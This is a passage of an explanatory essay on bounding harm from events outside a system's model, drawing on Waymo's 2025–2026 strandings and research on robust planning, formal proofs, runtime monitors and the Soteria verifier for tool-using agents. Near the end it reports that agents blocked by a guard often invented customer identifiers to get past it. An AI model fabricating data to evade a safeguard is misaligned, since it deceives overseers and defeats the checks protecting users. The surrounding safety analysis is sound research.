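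Waymo disagreed that the rules needed to change. It told the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's current rule-making, because its cars had recognised dark signals in the vast majority of cases and it had already identified improvements. This argument is more relevant to how individual cars behave than to Koopman's question about what a whole fleet would do in an earthquake.

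The CPUC questioned Waymo at a conference on 9 January 2026. Waymo's representative refused to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). One of the commission's judges had already asked for this number in writing on 6 January, and Waymo supplied its figures on 30 January. The DMV had said in December that it was drafting rules on the standards remote drivers must meet. In November 2026 it barred Waymo from the state's freeways because of incidents there involving construction sites and emergency vehicles, not because of the blackout. TuttoTech's *Waymo sospende i robotaxi a San Francisco dopo numerosi blocchi* (2026) says that, starting in 2028, California will also fine robotaxis that obstruct emergency vehicles.

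### Later strandings in July and November 2026

Two events in San Francisco gave some evidence of whether Waymo had fixed more than its cars' response to dark traffic signals. On 4 July 2026, dozens of its cars got stuck in the Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge, as crowds left a firework display. Some were stuck so long that they had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Waymo blamed extreme congestion.

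Many people in the area also lost mobile-phone service. Koopman told the station that a car without communications cannot get help, and that Waymo has only a few dozen remote assistants, too few to free 100 cars at once. If lost communications did strand the cars, the new alert would have been little use, because it counts requests that would not have arrived. But the report does not establish that lost communications stranded them. Human drivers spent hours in the same jam, and a car that never needed remote help might have done no better. The case mainly shows that marking blackouts does not protect the fleet from other events that affect many cars at once, including scheduled ones like this.

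The floods are more informative because Waymo had already changed its software to deal with high water. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio, Texas, and the current swept it into a creek. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles and began restricting access to areas at risk of flash floods. In May, after a first software update, a Waymo car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta.

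In San Francisco on 18 November, most of the trouble came from Waymo cars that stopped in front of the water and blocked the road. One stopped in one of the few passable lanes of Oak Street, and other drivers had to steer into deeper water to get round it. Stopping protected the car and its passengers but exposed other drivers to the water. TuttoTech suggests that Waymo chose to have its cars stop when they are unsure whether a street is passable, which is a guess but fits the reports.

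The remote staff also had a harder job during the flood than during the blackout. One passenger's car stopped at a flooded junction, and three specialists needed half an hour to move it to the right-hand lane. A centre that can answer 50 simple confirmation requests a minute may manage only a few such cases an hour, which means far fewer cars can overload it. The blackout would therefore be a poor guide to how many staff a flood requires.

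Waymo's preparation had improved in other ways. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that, according to the company, it had watched the storm for hours beforehand, reduced the number of cars on the road and kept in touch with emergency managers. The mayor counted at least five stranded cars, far fewer than the stops during the blackout, though the figures measure different things and the flood affected the city differently. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that Waymo paused the service before the next storms, at 4 am on 23 November, after several days of talks with the city.

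Of the changes, taking cars off the road early seems to have carried over best, since it works for any event that somebody can forecast, even if the car doesn't understand the event. It would not help in an earthquake, when every car would already be on the road and the staff, the phone network and the depots might all be affected. On the day of the blackout, Waymo's own facilities had lost power by about 3 pm.

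### One car's mistake and a fleet's

Cruise's car misread a single situation. An engineer could have exposed the error in a simulator with one car and one person on the ground, and a software update could correct it. A similar test would probably have missed Waymo's problem, because one car at a dark signal would nearly always have crossed safely or waited briefly for an answer. Each car's caution was reasonable on its own. To find the fault, somebody had to multiply the expected requests per car by the number of cars and compare the result with the number of staff, which requires no model of driving.

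Baidu's robotaxis, like Waymo's, can stop in large numbers at once. At least a hundred halted in traffic in a Chinese city in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

The two cases also required opposite actions. Cruise's car should have stayed where it was, while many of Waymo's cars should have kept moving or at least cleared the junction. A designer who studied only the Cruise case might make every car wait for a person's permission after anything unusual. In a blackout or an earthquake, that rule would send even more requests to the same few dozen people.

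## What a safety bound says about events outside the model

A safety check often produces a number, such as "this plan has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm". A certified bound like this holds only within the world model, and a short calculation shows how much higher the real risk can be.

### The e + p·h inequality

Suppose a check certifies that a plan's probability of harm is at most e as long as no unmodelled event occurs. Let p be the probability that such an event does occur, and let h be the conditional harm if it does. The event either occurs or does not, so

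P(harm) = (1 − p) × P(harm if the event does not occur) + p × h

The probability of harm without the event is at most e, and multiplying it by 1 − p cannot make it larger. Therefore

P(harm) ≤ e + p·h

Suppose the checker certifies a yearly e of 0.000001 for the storage agent, and the data centre fails with a yearly probability p of 0.001. If engineers could rebuild the login server by hand in 40% of cases, h is 0.6. The total is then 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.6, or about 0.0006, which is about 600 times the certified bound. The company would face this risk even if the checker were entirely right about ordinary running.

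Improving the check would hardly help. If a tester reduced e to one in a billion, the total would fall from 0.000601 to just over 0.0006, because the probability of harm can't be lower than p·h. A bound that covers only the afternoon in which the agent deletes the snapshots also leaves out nearly all of the risk, because the snapshots stay deleted. Over ten years, the probability of losing the data this way rises to about 0.006.

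In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) apply the same reasoning to scientific reports on catastrophic risks, considering whether a report's argument is sound rather than whether an event occurs. In their example, a report estimates the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also 1 in 1,000, the overall risk is just over one in a million. They consider this flaw rate optimistic. A statistical model of medical journals suggested that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers do not warrant retraction.

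An argument can fail because its theory, model or calculations are wrong, and omitting an event is a failure of the model. Ord and colleagues give the example of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which released 15 megatons when its designers had predicted 4 to 8. The designers understood the relevant theory, but their model left out a lithium-7 reaction that supplied most of the energy, so rechecking the arithmetic would not have revealed the error.

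An unknown flaw could make the true risk higher or lower than the estimate. Ord and colleagues argue that when the estimate is extremely low, nearly any other value would be higher. This argument holds for an estimate of one in a million, but not for one of 40%.

They also discuss the worry that the argument forbids everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. So p·h should count against a plan only to the extent that it is larger under that plan than under the alternatives. Deleting the snapshots meets this test because it makes a recovery more likely to fail through a specific mechanism.

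### Studying conditional harm without knowing p

The inequality can still be useful for an event that nobody has modelled. Nobody has a good estimate of p for such an event, but engineers can often measure h separately, for example by rehearsing a recovery in a test region.

Knowing h is enough to compare some plans. If h is 0.05 when the company keeps the snapshots and 0.6 when it deletes them, deleting them makes this kind of loss 12 times as likely, whether the data centre fails once in a century or once in 100,000 years. This assumes that p is the same under both plans, which is reasonable for deleting snapshots but not for moving the servers to a cheaper building on a flood plain.

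The company can also work out how small p would have to be. If it tolerates a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 and h is 0.6, the data centre must fail no more than about once in 67,000 years. Nobody could defend that figure, so the company can reject the plan without settling on a better estimate of p.

Ord and colleagues did a similar calculation for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some critics feared could destroy the Earth. They supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. If the argument was flawed, the chance of disaster would then have to be below 0.15%, which they thought too bold to assume without a substantive argument. They stress that the numbers are illustrative.

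To measure h, someone has to name the situation, but not its cause. For example, a fire, a flood or a supplier's bankruptcy could each cause the loss of the first region, and one rehearsal tests the plan against all of them if they leave the company in the same position. Each additional situation adds its own term to the bound, which becomes e + p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …. A low h for one situation is no evidence that h is low for the others. For a situation that nobody has imagined, both h and p are unknown.

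### The optimiser's curse

The inequality applies to a single plan, but an agent usually picks its plan from many candidates, and this selection introduces its own error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) examines what happens when people choose the option with the highest estimated value.

Suppose three options are all worth zero, and an analyst estimates each one with a random error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Every estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three is 0.85 on average, so anyone who chooses that option and expects to get its estimated value will be disappointed by an average of 0.85. The expected disappointment is about 2.5 with 100 such options and about 3.2 with 1,000. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, replaced some simulation results but kept the conclusion that disappointment is smaller when the options'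 true values are further apart, because errors are then less likely to determine which option is chosen.

An agent that picks the plan with the lowest estimated risk has the same problem, and omissions from the model can make the problem much worse. Suppose 100 plans save equal amounts of money. The model correctly estimates the risk of 95 of them at 1 in 10,000. The other five delete something whose only use is missing from the model, so it estimates their risk at 1 in 100,000 when it is really 1 in 1,000. An agent that minimises estimated risk would always pick one of these five, whereas a random choice would pick one 5% of the time.

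Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The analyst moves each estimate towards what they expect such options to be worth, and moves it further if the estimates are less reliable. If the errors vary as much as the true values do, each estimate moves halfway. In the example with three worthless options, the true values do not vary, so every estimate correctly moves all the way to zero.

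The adjustment gives the analyst a more realistic expectation, but does not necessarily lead to a better choice. If all the estimates are equally unreliable, they move by the same proportion and keep their order, so the agent picks the same plan as before. It would choose differently only if someone could tell which estimates were less reliable. That's hard for omitted events, because the five dangerous plans look as well understood as the rest in data from ordinary running. A more promising response is to investigate the winning plan's h by a method that does not use the model.

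### The beta-factor model

A second safeguard is a natural way to reduce the risk that remains. Consider two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which they need to work. If their failures are independent, both fail once in a million demands. Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to correct this figure for common-cause failures. They assume that a fraction β of each safeguard's failures comes from causes that disable both at once. With a β of 5%, the calculation is:

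- Shared causes disable both with probability 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005.
- Separate causes disable both with probability (0.95 × 0.001)², or about 0.0000009.
- The total is about 0.000051, or roughly once in 20,000 demands.

This is about 50 times what it would be if the failures were independent. It nearly fits the formula e + p·h, where e covers the independent failures, p is the shared cause's probability of 0.00005, and h is 1.

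A third safeguard with the same shared weakness would leave the total at about 0.00005. Making each safeguard ten times as reliable would reduce the total by a factor of ten, compared with a factor of 100 if the safeguards were independent. Halving β would roughly halve the total, so it is often worth spending money on making the second safeguard different from the first rather than more reliable. Ariane 5's two inertial units ran the same program on the same input, which put β close to 100% for the error that destroyed the rocket.

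Wang and colleagues warn of the same problem in AI systems where one network both predicts the future and scores possible actions. Anything the network has not learned can affect both the proposal and its evaluation.

Arguments for safety can also share weaknesses. Ord and colleagues praise a report on the collider for giving three successive arguments against dangerous black holes. Several theories imply that such black holes would decay almost immediately. If they did not decay, current physics suggests that they would keep their electric charge, and the charged ones that cosmic rays produce should already have done visible damage. Even if this argument also failed, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars long ago. The combination is much stronger than any one argument. But if two arguments each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed,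 and 5% of those flaws affected both, they would fail together about once in 20,000 times, rather than the once in a million expected if their flaws were independent.

The model's weak point is β, and the 5% used here is only an example. Engineers estimate β from records of joint failures, which are scarce, and two newly built AI checkers may have none.

### Robust decision processes

A planner can also allow for errors in its model while it is choosing a plan. A Markov decision process describes a problem as a list of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state after each action, and the reward for each step. An ordinary planner takes these probabilities as correct. Iyengar (2005), in *Robust Dynamic Programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, replaced them with an uncertainty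 set, a range of probabilities that might be true. The planner assumes the worst member of the set and chooses the action that does best under that assumption:

V(s) = max over a { min over P in U(s, a) { Σ P(s′) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′)] } }

Here V(s) is the expected total reward the planner can guarantee from state s, and a is an action. U(s, a) is the uncertainty set for that state and action, and P is one assignment of probabilities from that set. The sum runs over every possible next state s′, r is the reward for the step, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

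The guarantee covers everything in the uncertainty set and nothing outside it. One common choice of set is a Kullback–Leibler ball. If the model gives outcome i a probability mᵢ and an alternative gives it qᵢ, the divergence of the alternative from the model is the sum of qᵢ·ln(qᵢ/mᵢ) over all outcomes. The ball contains every alternative whose divergence is at most a chosen radius. With a radius of 0.01, an event that has a one-in-a-million chance under the model can rise to about 0.0016, or 1,600 times as likely. An event with zero probability under the model stays at zero however large the radius, because any positive qᵢ would be divided by zero and make the divergence infinite.

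A total-variation ball limits how much probability can move between outcomes. A radius of 0.01 allows up to one percentage point to move to any state on the model's list, including one that had zero probability.

These sets lead to different decisions in the storage example. Suppose deleting the snapshots saves $2,000 a year and losing the data would cost $10 million. Suppose also that recovery fails 5% of the time with the snapshots and 60% without them. The table gives each option's worst-case expected result for one year.

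| Model's yearly probability of losing the data centre | Uncertainty set | Highest probability allowed | Keep snapshots | Delete snapshots | Planner's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One in a million | None | 0.000001 | −$0.50 | +$1,994 | Delete |
| One in a million | Kullback–Leibler, 0.01 | 0.0016 | −$800 | −$7,600 | Keep |
| Zero | Kullback–Leibler, 0.01 | 0 | $0 | +$2,000 | Delete |
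| Zero | Total variation, 0.01 | 0.01 | −$5,000 | −$58,000 | Keep |
| No such state in the model | Either | None | $0 | +$2,000 | Delete |

The true probability is 0.001, so keeping the snapshots is the better choice. The Kullback–Leibler ball corrects the planner's mistake about a rare event, but not the omission of one. The total-variation ball corrects both, provided the model has a state for the loss of the data centre to which probability can be assigned. The model also needs the figures of 5% and 60%, because a planner that believed recovery worked equally well without the snapshots would delete them in every row.

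Some versions of the Kullback–Leibler ball swap the model and the alternative in the formula. With a radius of 0.01, an event that has zero probability under the model can then have a probability of up to about 1% under an alternative, so anyone relying on such a guarantee should check which version the planner uses.

The total-variation ball can also make a planner far too cautious. In the standard theory, the planner assumes the worst allowed probabilities at every step. If that means a 1% chance of disaster at each of 100 steps, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%, and the planner may reject nearly every long plan. The radius sets how much probability to reserve for things that have never happened, and ordinary operating data give little basis for choosing it.

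### Bounding harm over plausible theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, replace the range of probabilities with a collection of theories about how the world works. Their proposal builds on Guaranteed Safe AI, a research programme that aims for systems with quantitative safety guarantees. They describe a committee whose members hold different theories, all compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could miss a danger that only this member predicts. Using the highest probability of harm predicted by any member can't underestimate the risk, because the correct prediction can't be higher.

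The method drops the least plausible theories. It gives each theory a prior probability and updates it as data arrive. It then ranks the theories from most to least probable, and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it.

Suppose a checker asks what would happen if the company deleted the snapshots and later had to run a recovery. It has three theories:

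- The recovery does not use an old snapshot (90% probable), and fails 5% of the time.
- The recovery uses one that engineers can easily replace (9% probable), and fails 10% of the time.
- The recovery depends on one that they can't easily replace (1% probable), and fails 60% of the time.

Averaging over the theories gives a 6% chance of failure. With an α of 0.05, the checker keeps the two more probable theories and reports 10%. With an α of 0.005, it keeps all three and reports 60%.

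Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the reported figure is never below the true probability of harm, at any moment or for any action considered. This holds even if the data are not independent samples. If the true theory has a prior of 1 in 1,000 and the company wants 95% confidence, α must be below 0.00005. With α that small, the checker has to consider some very improbable theories.

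The guarantee does not require the event to have happened before, which is an advantage here. All three theories about the recovery predict the same observations during normal operation, so seven months of it do not make the dangerous theory any less probable relative to the others. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about two theories that differ only in what happens if the system for recording harm breaks down. While that system works, the data cannot favour either theory.

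The guarantee requires the true theory to have been in the collection from the start, with a prior above zero. A theory with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the data, just as an event with zero probability does in a Kullback–Leibler ball. If the true theory is missing and the data are independent samples, belief concentrates on the theories whose predictions of the data are closest to those of the true theory. A theory can predict every bill and test result and still leave out the recovery procedure.

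Bengio and colleagues also tested the method on a small simulated problem. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps and tried to earn high rewards, but a reward above a threshold caused an explosion and ended the episode. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each guard. With a low α, the guard blocked nearly every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With an α close to 1, it blocked very few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a guard that averaged over the theories.

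Even a guard that knew the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted any action with a risk of up to 10%. If every action carried that risk, a plan of 25 actions would have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. A bound that looks acceptable for each action can therefore allow a very high risk over the whole plan.

Nobody yet knows how to calculate these probabilities efficiently for realistic problems, or how to limit the excess caution. Bengio and colleagues expect to estimate the probabilities with a neural network, and ask how to ensure that an agent has not learned to find loopholes in it. Exploiting such loopholes would be an extreme case of the optimiser's curse.

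### Asking for help

An agent could instead ask someone who knows more. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that meets a long series of situations and in each one either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates what to do. The agent never observes how risky its actions were. The aim is to avoid catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, nearly as well as the mentor would, while asking for help less and less often.

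In the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor at a rate falling towards zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof uses situations that fall into many groups, where an answer about one group gives no information about the others.

For example, suppose an agent faces a million two-option decisions, spread evenly over 10,000 groups. It can ask 1,000 questions, so about 900,000 decisions fall into groups it has never asked about. It guesses on those and gets half wrong. If each wrong guess carries a 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe, the agent has only about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding one.

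The paper's positive result needs further assumptions. The agent must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and this class must be simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting where no mistake is catastrophic. The problem must also allow "local generalisation", meaning that an action the mentor recommends in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The agent then learns a policy from the mentor's answers and mostly follows it, but asks the mentor whenever the current situation is too different from those where the mentor recommended the action the policy proposes. Learning keeps the number of mistakes low, and asking about unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each mistake can be. As the series gets longer, both the extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of situations in which the agent asks approach zero.

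Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents that must also earn rewards in a world where some actions cannot be undone. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the number of questions the agent asks grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T steps. With ten numbers and a million steps, this is about 530,000 questions before any constant factors, or about one for every two steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the growth is barely slower than T when n is large, and suggest that giving the agent data to start with could reduce it considerably.

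This approach can handle an event that nobody listed in advance, but only if the danger is visible when the agent acts. Both papers assume that the agent can accurately tell how similar two situations are, and the 2025 paper also assumes that it can observe everything relevant. The storage agent met neither assumption. In its inventory and access log, the crucial snapshot looked like hundreds of other unread disk copies that a mentor would have told it to delete, so it would have had no reason to ask. The recovery seven months later was an unfamiliar situation, but by then a mentor's answer could not bring the snapshot back.

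The agent also needs a mentor who knows the answer. Both results compare the agent with the mentor, so if the mentor has never read the recovery procedure and approves the deletion, the company can lose its data even though the agent matches the mentor perfectly. Someone must also be free to answer. Waymo's remote staff were not free when hundreds of cars reached dark traffic signals on the same evening.

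A simple change would be to have the agent ask before every permanent deletion, however familiar it looks. The agent would then have raised the question in time, but it would also have asked many more questions, most of them about snapshots that really were useless. The person answering would still need a way to find out which snapshot the recovery procedure used.

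## Proofs about plans and the monitoring of their assumptions

A checker can prove that a deletion is safe, without asking a person, by working out every state of the world that could follow and confirming that none is harmful. The proof covers long, improbable sequences of events that no tester would think to try, but only if the checker's model includes those events. Planning researchers have been adding outside events to their models since the 1990s, and others have built monitors that report when the real world stops matching the model.

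### Planning around outside events

Classical planning programs assumed that only the agent's actions changed the world. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are facts it adds or removes. The program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. *Planning with External Events* (Blythe, 2013; first presented in 1994) also describes outside events by their preconditions and effects, and gives each event a fixed probability of happening in each unit of time while its preconditions hold.

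In Blythe's example, a planner has to get a package from the post office in Pittsburgh to the one in Seattle. It starts by ignoring all events and produces the obvious plan. A taxi takes the package to the airport, a plane flies it to Seattle, and a Seattle taxi drives from the post office to the airport to collect it. The planner then looks for places where the plan relies on something staying as it is, and finds two events that could interfere:

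- Each taxi has a 20% chance per hour of moving between the post office and the airport on its own. The Seattle taxi stands idle for six hours, so the chance that it has left the post office when the plan needs it is (1 − 0.6⁶)/2, or 47.7%.
- An unprotected package at an airport has a 10% chance per hour of getting lost, and the taxi needs an hour to get there.

The planner can repair a plan by adding a branch for what to do after the event, by removing one of the event's preconditions, or by shortening the time in which the event can happen. For the taxi, it adds a branch that skips the drive if the taxi is already at the airport. No branch would bring back a lost package, so the planner puts the package in a locker until the taxi arrives, which removes the precondition that the package is unprotected.

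The plan also relies on the package staying in the taxi during each drive. The planner treats this as certain because no event on its list can change it. Even if its list of events is poor, the planner's search produces a useful list of assumptions, which covers everything the plan relies on staying the same. A courier who read those assumptions might know about thefts from taxis.

A complete search is difficult even for the events on the list. Blythe showed that finding every chain of events that could defeat a plan is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it quickly for all large problems. His program looked for only some of these chains.

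### Searching every reachable state

Blythe's planner calculates how likely a plan is to succeed, whereas a safety proof establishes whether the plan can lead to harm at all. To attempt such a proof, a checker needs a starting state, the plan's actions, a list of outside events and a set of forbidden states. It begins with the starting state, adds every state that one action or event could produce, and repeats this from the new states until it finds nothing new. If none of these states is forbidden, no course of events in the model leads to harm. Otherwise, the path to a forbidden state is a counterexample. Younas's model of the AWS outage worked this way.

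The storage example is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the newer backups always exist, so the only facts that can change are whether the data centre is running and whether the old snapshot exists. The plan has one action, which deletes the snapshot. The forbidden state is when the data centre is down and the snapshot is gone, because the company cannot then recover.

| Data centre | Old snapshot | Forbidden? | No events in the model | At most one data-centre failure |
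| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running | Kept | No | Reachable | Reachable |
| Running | Deleted | No | Reachable | Reachable |
| Down | Kept | No | Not reachable | Reachable |
| Down | Deleted | Yes | Not reachable | Reachable |

With no events in the model, the checker finds two states, both harmless, and the plan passes. When the model's list of events includes a data-centre failure, the checker finds all four states and the plan fails.

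Planning researchers call a plan k-fault-tolerant if it still works when up to k faults occur. Carmel Domshlak analysed such plans in 2013. The faults in this work are usually actions that go wrong, but a checker can count outside events the same way. The storage plan then passes at k = 0 and fails at k = 1.

As in robust planning, the model must include the dependency as well as the event. If its builders had believed that recovery needed only the newer backups, they would not have forbidden the last state in the table, and the plan would have passed for any k.

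Raising k greatly increases the number of cases to check. With 30 steps and 20 possible events, there are 600 ways to place one event in a plan, about 180,000 ways to place two, and about 36 million ways to place three. Checkers reduce this work by merging routes that lead to the same state, but it still grows quickly. What k measures also depends on what the builders treat as one fault. If they list the loss of each of two regions as a separate fault, a plan can pass at k = 1 even though a common-cause failure, such as the loss of a shared login server, would disable both.

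Another approach limits how long the agent is exposed to harmful events. In 2020, Lukáš Chrpa, Jakub Gemrot and Martin Pilát proposed planning between "safe states", in which outside events cannot trap or destroy the agent even if it waits. The planner limits how many unsafe actions the agent takes before it reaches the next safe state. For a company that is moving its login server, this would mean keeping the time when neither copy works as short as possible. In the storage example, moving a snapshot to a cheap archive leaves the company in a safe state, because engineers can fetch it back. The company cannot return to a safe state after a permanent deletion, so the planner would reject that action, again provided that its model included the event and the dependency.

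### The ACAS X proofs

A checker cannot list every state of two moving aircraft, because their positions and speeds vary continuously. ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration, tells a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In work first published in 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues used a theorem prover to verify formulas that cover infinitely many states at once. For each kind of advice, a formula describes the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advice will avoid a near collision, defined as the aircraft being within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

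The basic proof assumes that the other aircraft keeps flying in a straight line at a constant speed. It also assumes that the pilot responds within a known time and changes the aircraft's vertical speed at no less than a known rate.

The researchers then compared their formulas with the advice that the version of ACAS X under development would give. They found encounters in which this advice could lead to a near collision even if all the assumptions held. In some of these, later advice could still keep the aircraft apart, so a conflict with a formula was not always a dangerous error. The comparison still gave the developers a list of specific encounters to examine, which is a success for proof that required no events outside the model.

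The assumption about the other aircraft is much more restrictive than it may sound. Suppose the advice would put a pilot 400 feet above a level-flying aircraft when they pass 20 seconds later. If the other aircraft starts to climb at 1,200 feet a minute, it gains 400 feet in those 20 seconds, and the two meet at the same height. The proof is still correct, but it no longer applies because the climb violates its assumption. Simulated stress tests can include such manoeuvres, but they may not find every dangerous one.

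### Checking assumptions during operation

Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer developed ModelPlex to detect when a proof has stopped applying. It uses the model from the proof to generate a monitor, a small program that compares each new measurement with the previous one and checks whether the model allows the change between them. It also produces a proof that the monitor is correct. As long as the check passes, the safety result proved for the model also holds for the measured behaviour of the real system. In the aircraft example, such a monitor would report the other aircraft's climb within a measurement or two, because the model keeps that aircraft's vertical speed constant.

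The possible responses after that depend on how much time and how many options remain. A pilot with 18 seconds left can follow new advice, and a robot can brake. ModelPlex can switch control to a fallback of this kind, and one version of its monitor checks one control cycle ahead so that the fallback starts while it can still work.

The fallback also needs a justification, which should not rest on the assumption that has just failed. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sketches such a fallback for a driverless car. As the car drives, monitors check whether it is still in the conditions its world model covers, and start a backup system if it is about to leave them. The backup has fewer safety requirements and makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings. Cruise's car had no such separation in 2023, because its decision to pull over depended on the same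 mistaken estimate of where the pedestrian was.

The proof assumes that the data centre keeps running, but monitoring that obvious assumption would have helped the storage company little, because the snapshot would already have been gone when the monitor detected a failure. Monitoring helps most when an assumption fails before the agent does something irreversible. Comparing the recovery procedure with the list of deletions every night would be more useful, but somebody would have to know to check the procedure.

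### Soteria

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines a proof before execution with monitoring during execution, for language-model agents that act by calling tools. The system, Soteria, starts from two kinds of formal rule. A tool's contract specifies what must be true before a call and what the result will be. A policy rule restricts the order of calls or the data passed between them. For example, under one airline rule, the agent must call a tool that confirms the passenger has not yet flown on a reservation before the agent cancels it.

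A language model writes the plan as a set of steps, with conditions for moving between them. In the paper's example, the plan looks up a reservation, calculates the hours since booking and cancels if there are 24 or fewer. The verifier, which uses an automated prover called Dafny, attaches to each step a logical description of all the values the plan's data could have there. It then tests whether any of those values could break a rule, without listing them one at a time. It rejects this plan because no path checks whether any flights have already been taken, and it reports the failed rule to the planner. The planner has eight retries. If it never produces a fully verified plan, the agent proceeds with the best partly verified one, and a monitor blocks any call that would break a rule.

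The researchers tested this on 207 airline, retail and office tasks with four language models. Soteria's agents broke no rules on any task, while each of the four comparison methods broke rules on at least 7% of tasks in every setting. Soteria also completed more tasks without violations. With Claude Opus 4.6, it completed 88% of the airline tasks, against 56% for the best alternative, and 90.4% of the retail tasks, against 46.5%. It completed only 18.6% of the office tasks. The same model without a guard completed 30.2%, but broke rules on most of the tasks it completed.

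The table helps identify which part of the system prevented the violations. It shows how many occurred on the 50 airline tasks as the researchers added one component at a time.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unverified plan | 13 | 27 |
| With verification | 10 | 24 |
| With verification and reusable sub-plans | 12 | 22 |
| With all of these and the monitor | 0 | 0 |

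Proving the plan safe made only a modest difference, because the agent was free to depart from it. The monitor brought violations to zero, which was almost guaranteed because it enforces the same rules the researchers used to count violations. The airline, retail and office tasks had 24, 33 and 41 rules respectively. Language models drafted the rules and people checked them, which took a few hours for each set. While auditing the results, the team still found and corrected rules that were missing or wrongly encoded. The finding of no violations therefore covers only the rules that were written down correctly.

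The proof explicitly assumes that each tool behaves as its contract describes, that any judgement the plan delegates to a language model meets its stated conditions, and that the plan contains no loops. Soteria checks the first assumption as it runs, and abandons the task if a tool's result contradicts its contract. ModelPlex uses the same idea. However, stopping halfway through a task can itself leave problems behind.

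The storage agent's deletions would pass all of these checks. The contract for deleting a snapshot might require that the snapshot is over a year old and that a newer backup exists, and guarantee that the snapshot is gone afterwards. Every deletion met those terms. But Soteria could enforce a better rule, which has the same form as the airline one. Before deleting a snapshot, the agent must have run a successful recovery rehearsal without it. That rule would have saved the company's data, and it is easy to write for someone who has already thought about recovery, but not for anyone else.

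An agent can also satisfy a rule about order with an out-of-date check. The airline rule requires a check before a cancellation but does not limit how long before, so the agent complies even if the passenger boards a flight between the two. In the AWS outage, the delayed program also checked before acting, but the check was out of date by the time it acted.

### How long a plan can be

Soteria's plans were short, with a median of eight states when ready-made sub-plans for standard procedures were available and 11 when they were not. The sub-plans also raised the share of plans that the verifier approved within the permitted retries, from 38 of 60 to 65 of 68. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 other studies and reports a similar limit on plan length. The verified systems it covers handle between 5 and 30 actions, whereas a realistic programming task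 may need hundreds.

One checker in the survey analyses workflows of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second, so size alone doesn't always prevent a check. But the checker needs the whole workflow in advance, and most agents choose each step after seeing the result of the last one. A monitor can follow such an agent, but it can't check steps the agent has not yet chosen.

Translating requirements into formal language may be the greater difficulty. On one benchmark the survey cites, 96.1% of the planning problems written by GPT-4o (2024) were grammatically valid, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. Current models may do considerably better, but mistranslations are worrying because a verifier checks a proof only against the formal requirement, so it cannot detect that the requirement itself is wrong.

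The survey also describes a study in which a guard blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. Blocked agents often invented customer identifiers to get past the guard. Soteria shows a blocked agent the remaining steps of the plan, which may partly explain why it did so much better, although the two studies used different models and benchmark versions. Dantas and colleagues give their lowest certainty rating to this finding and to six of the other eight main claims they assess. Each of these claims rests on one or two studies.

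### Guaranteed Safe AI

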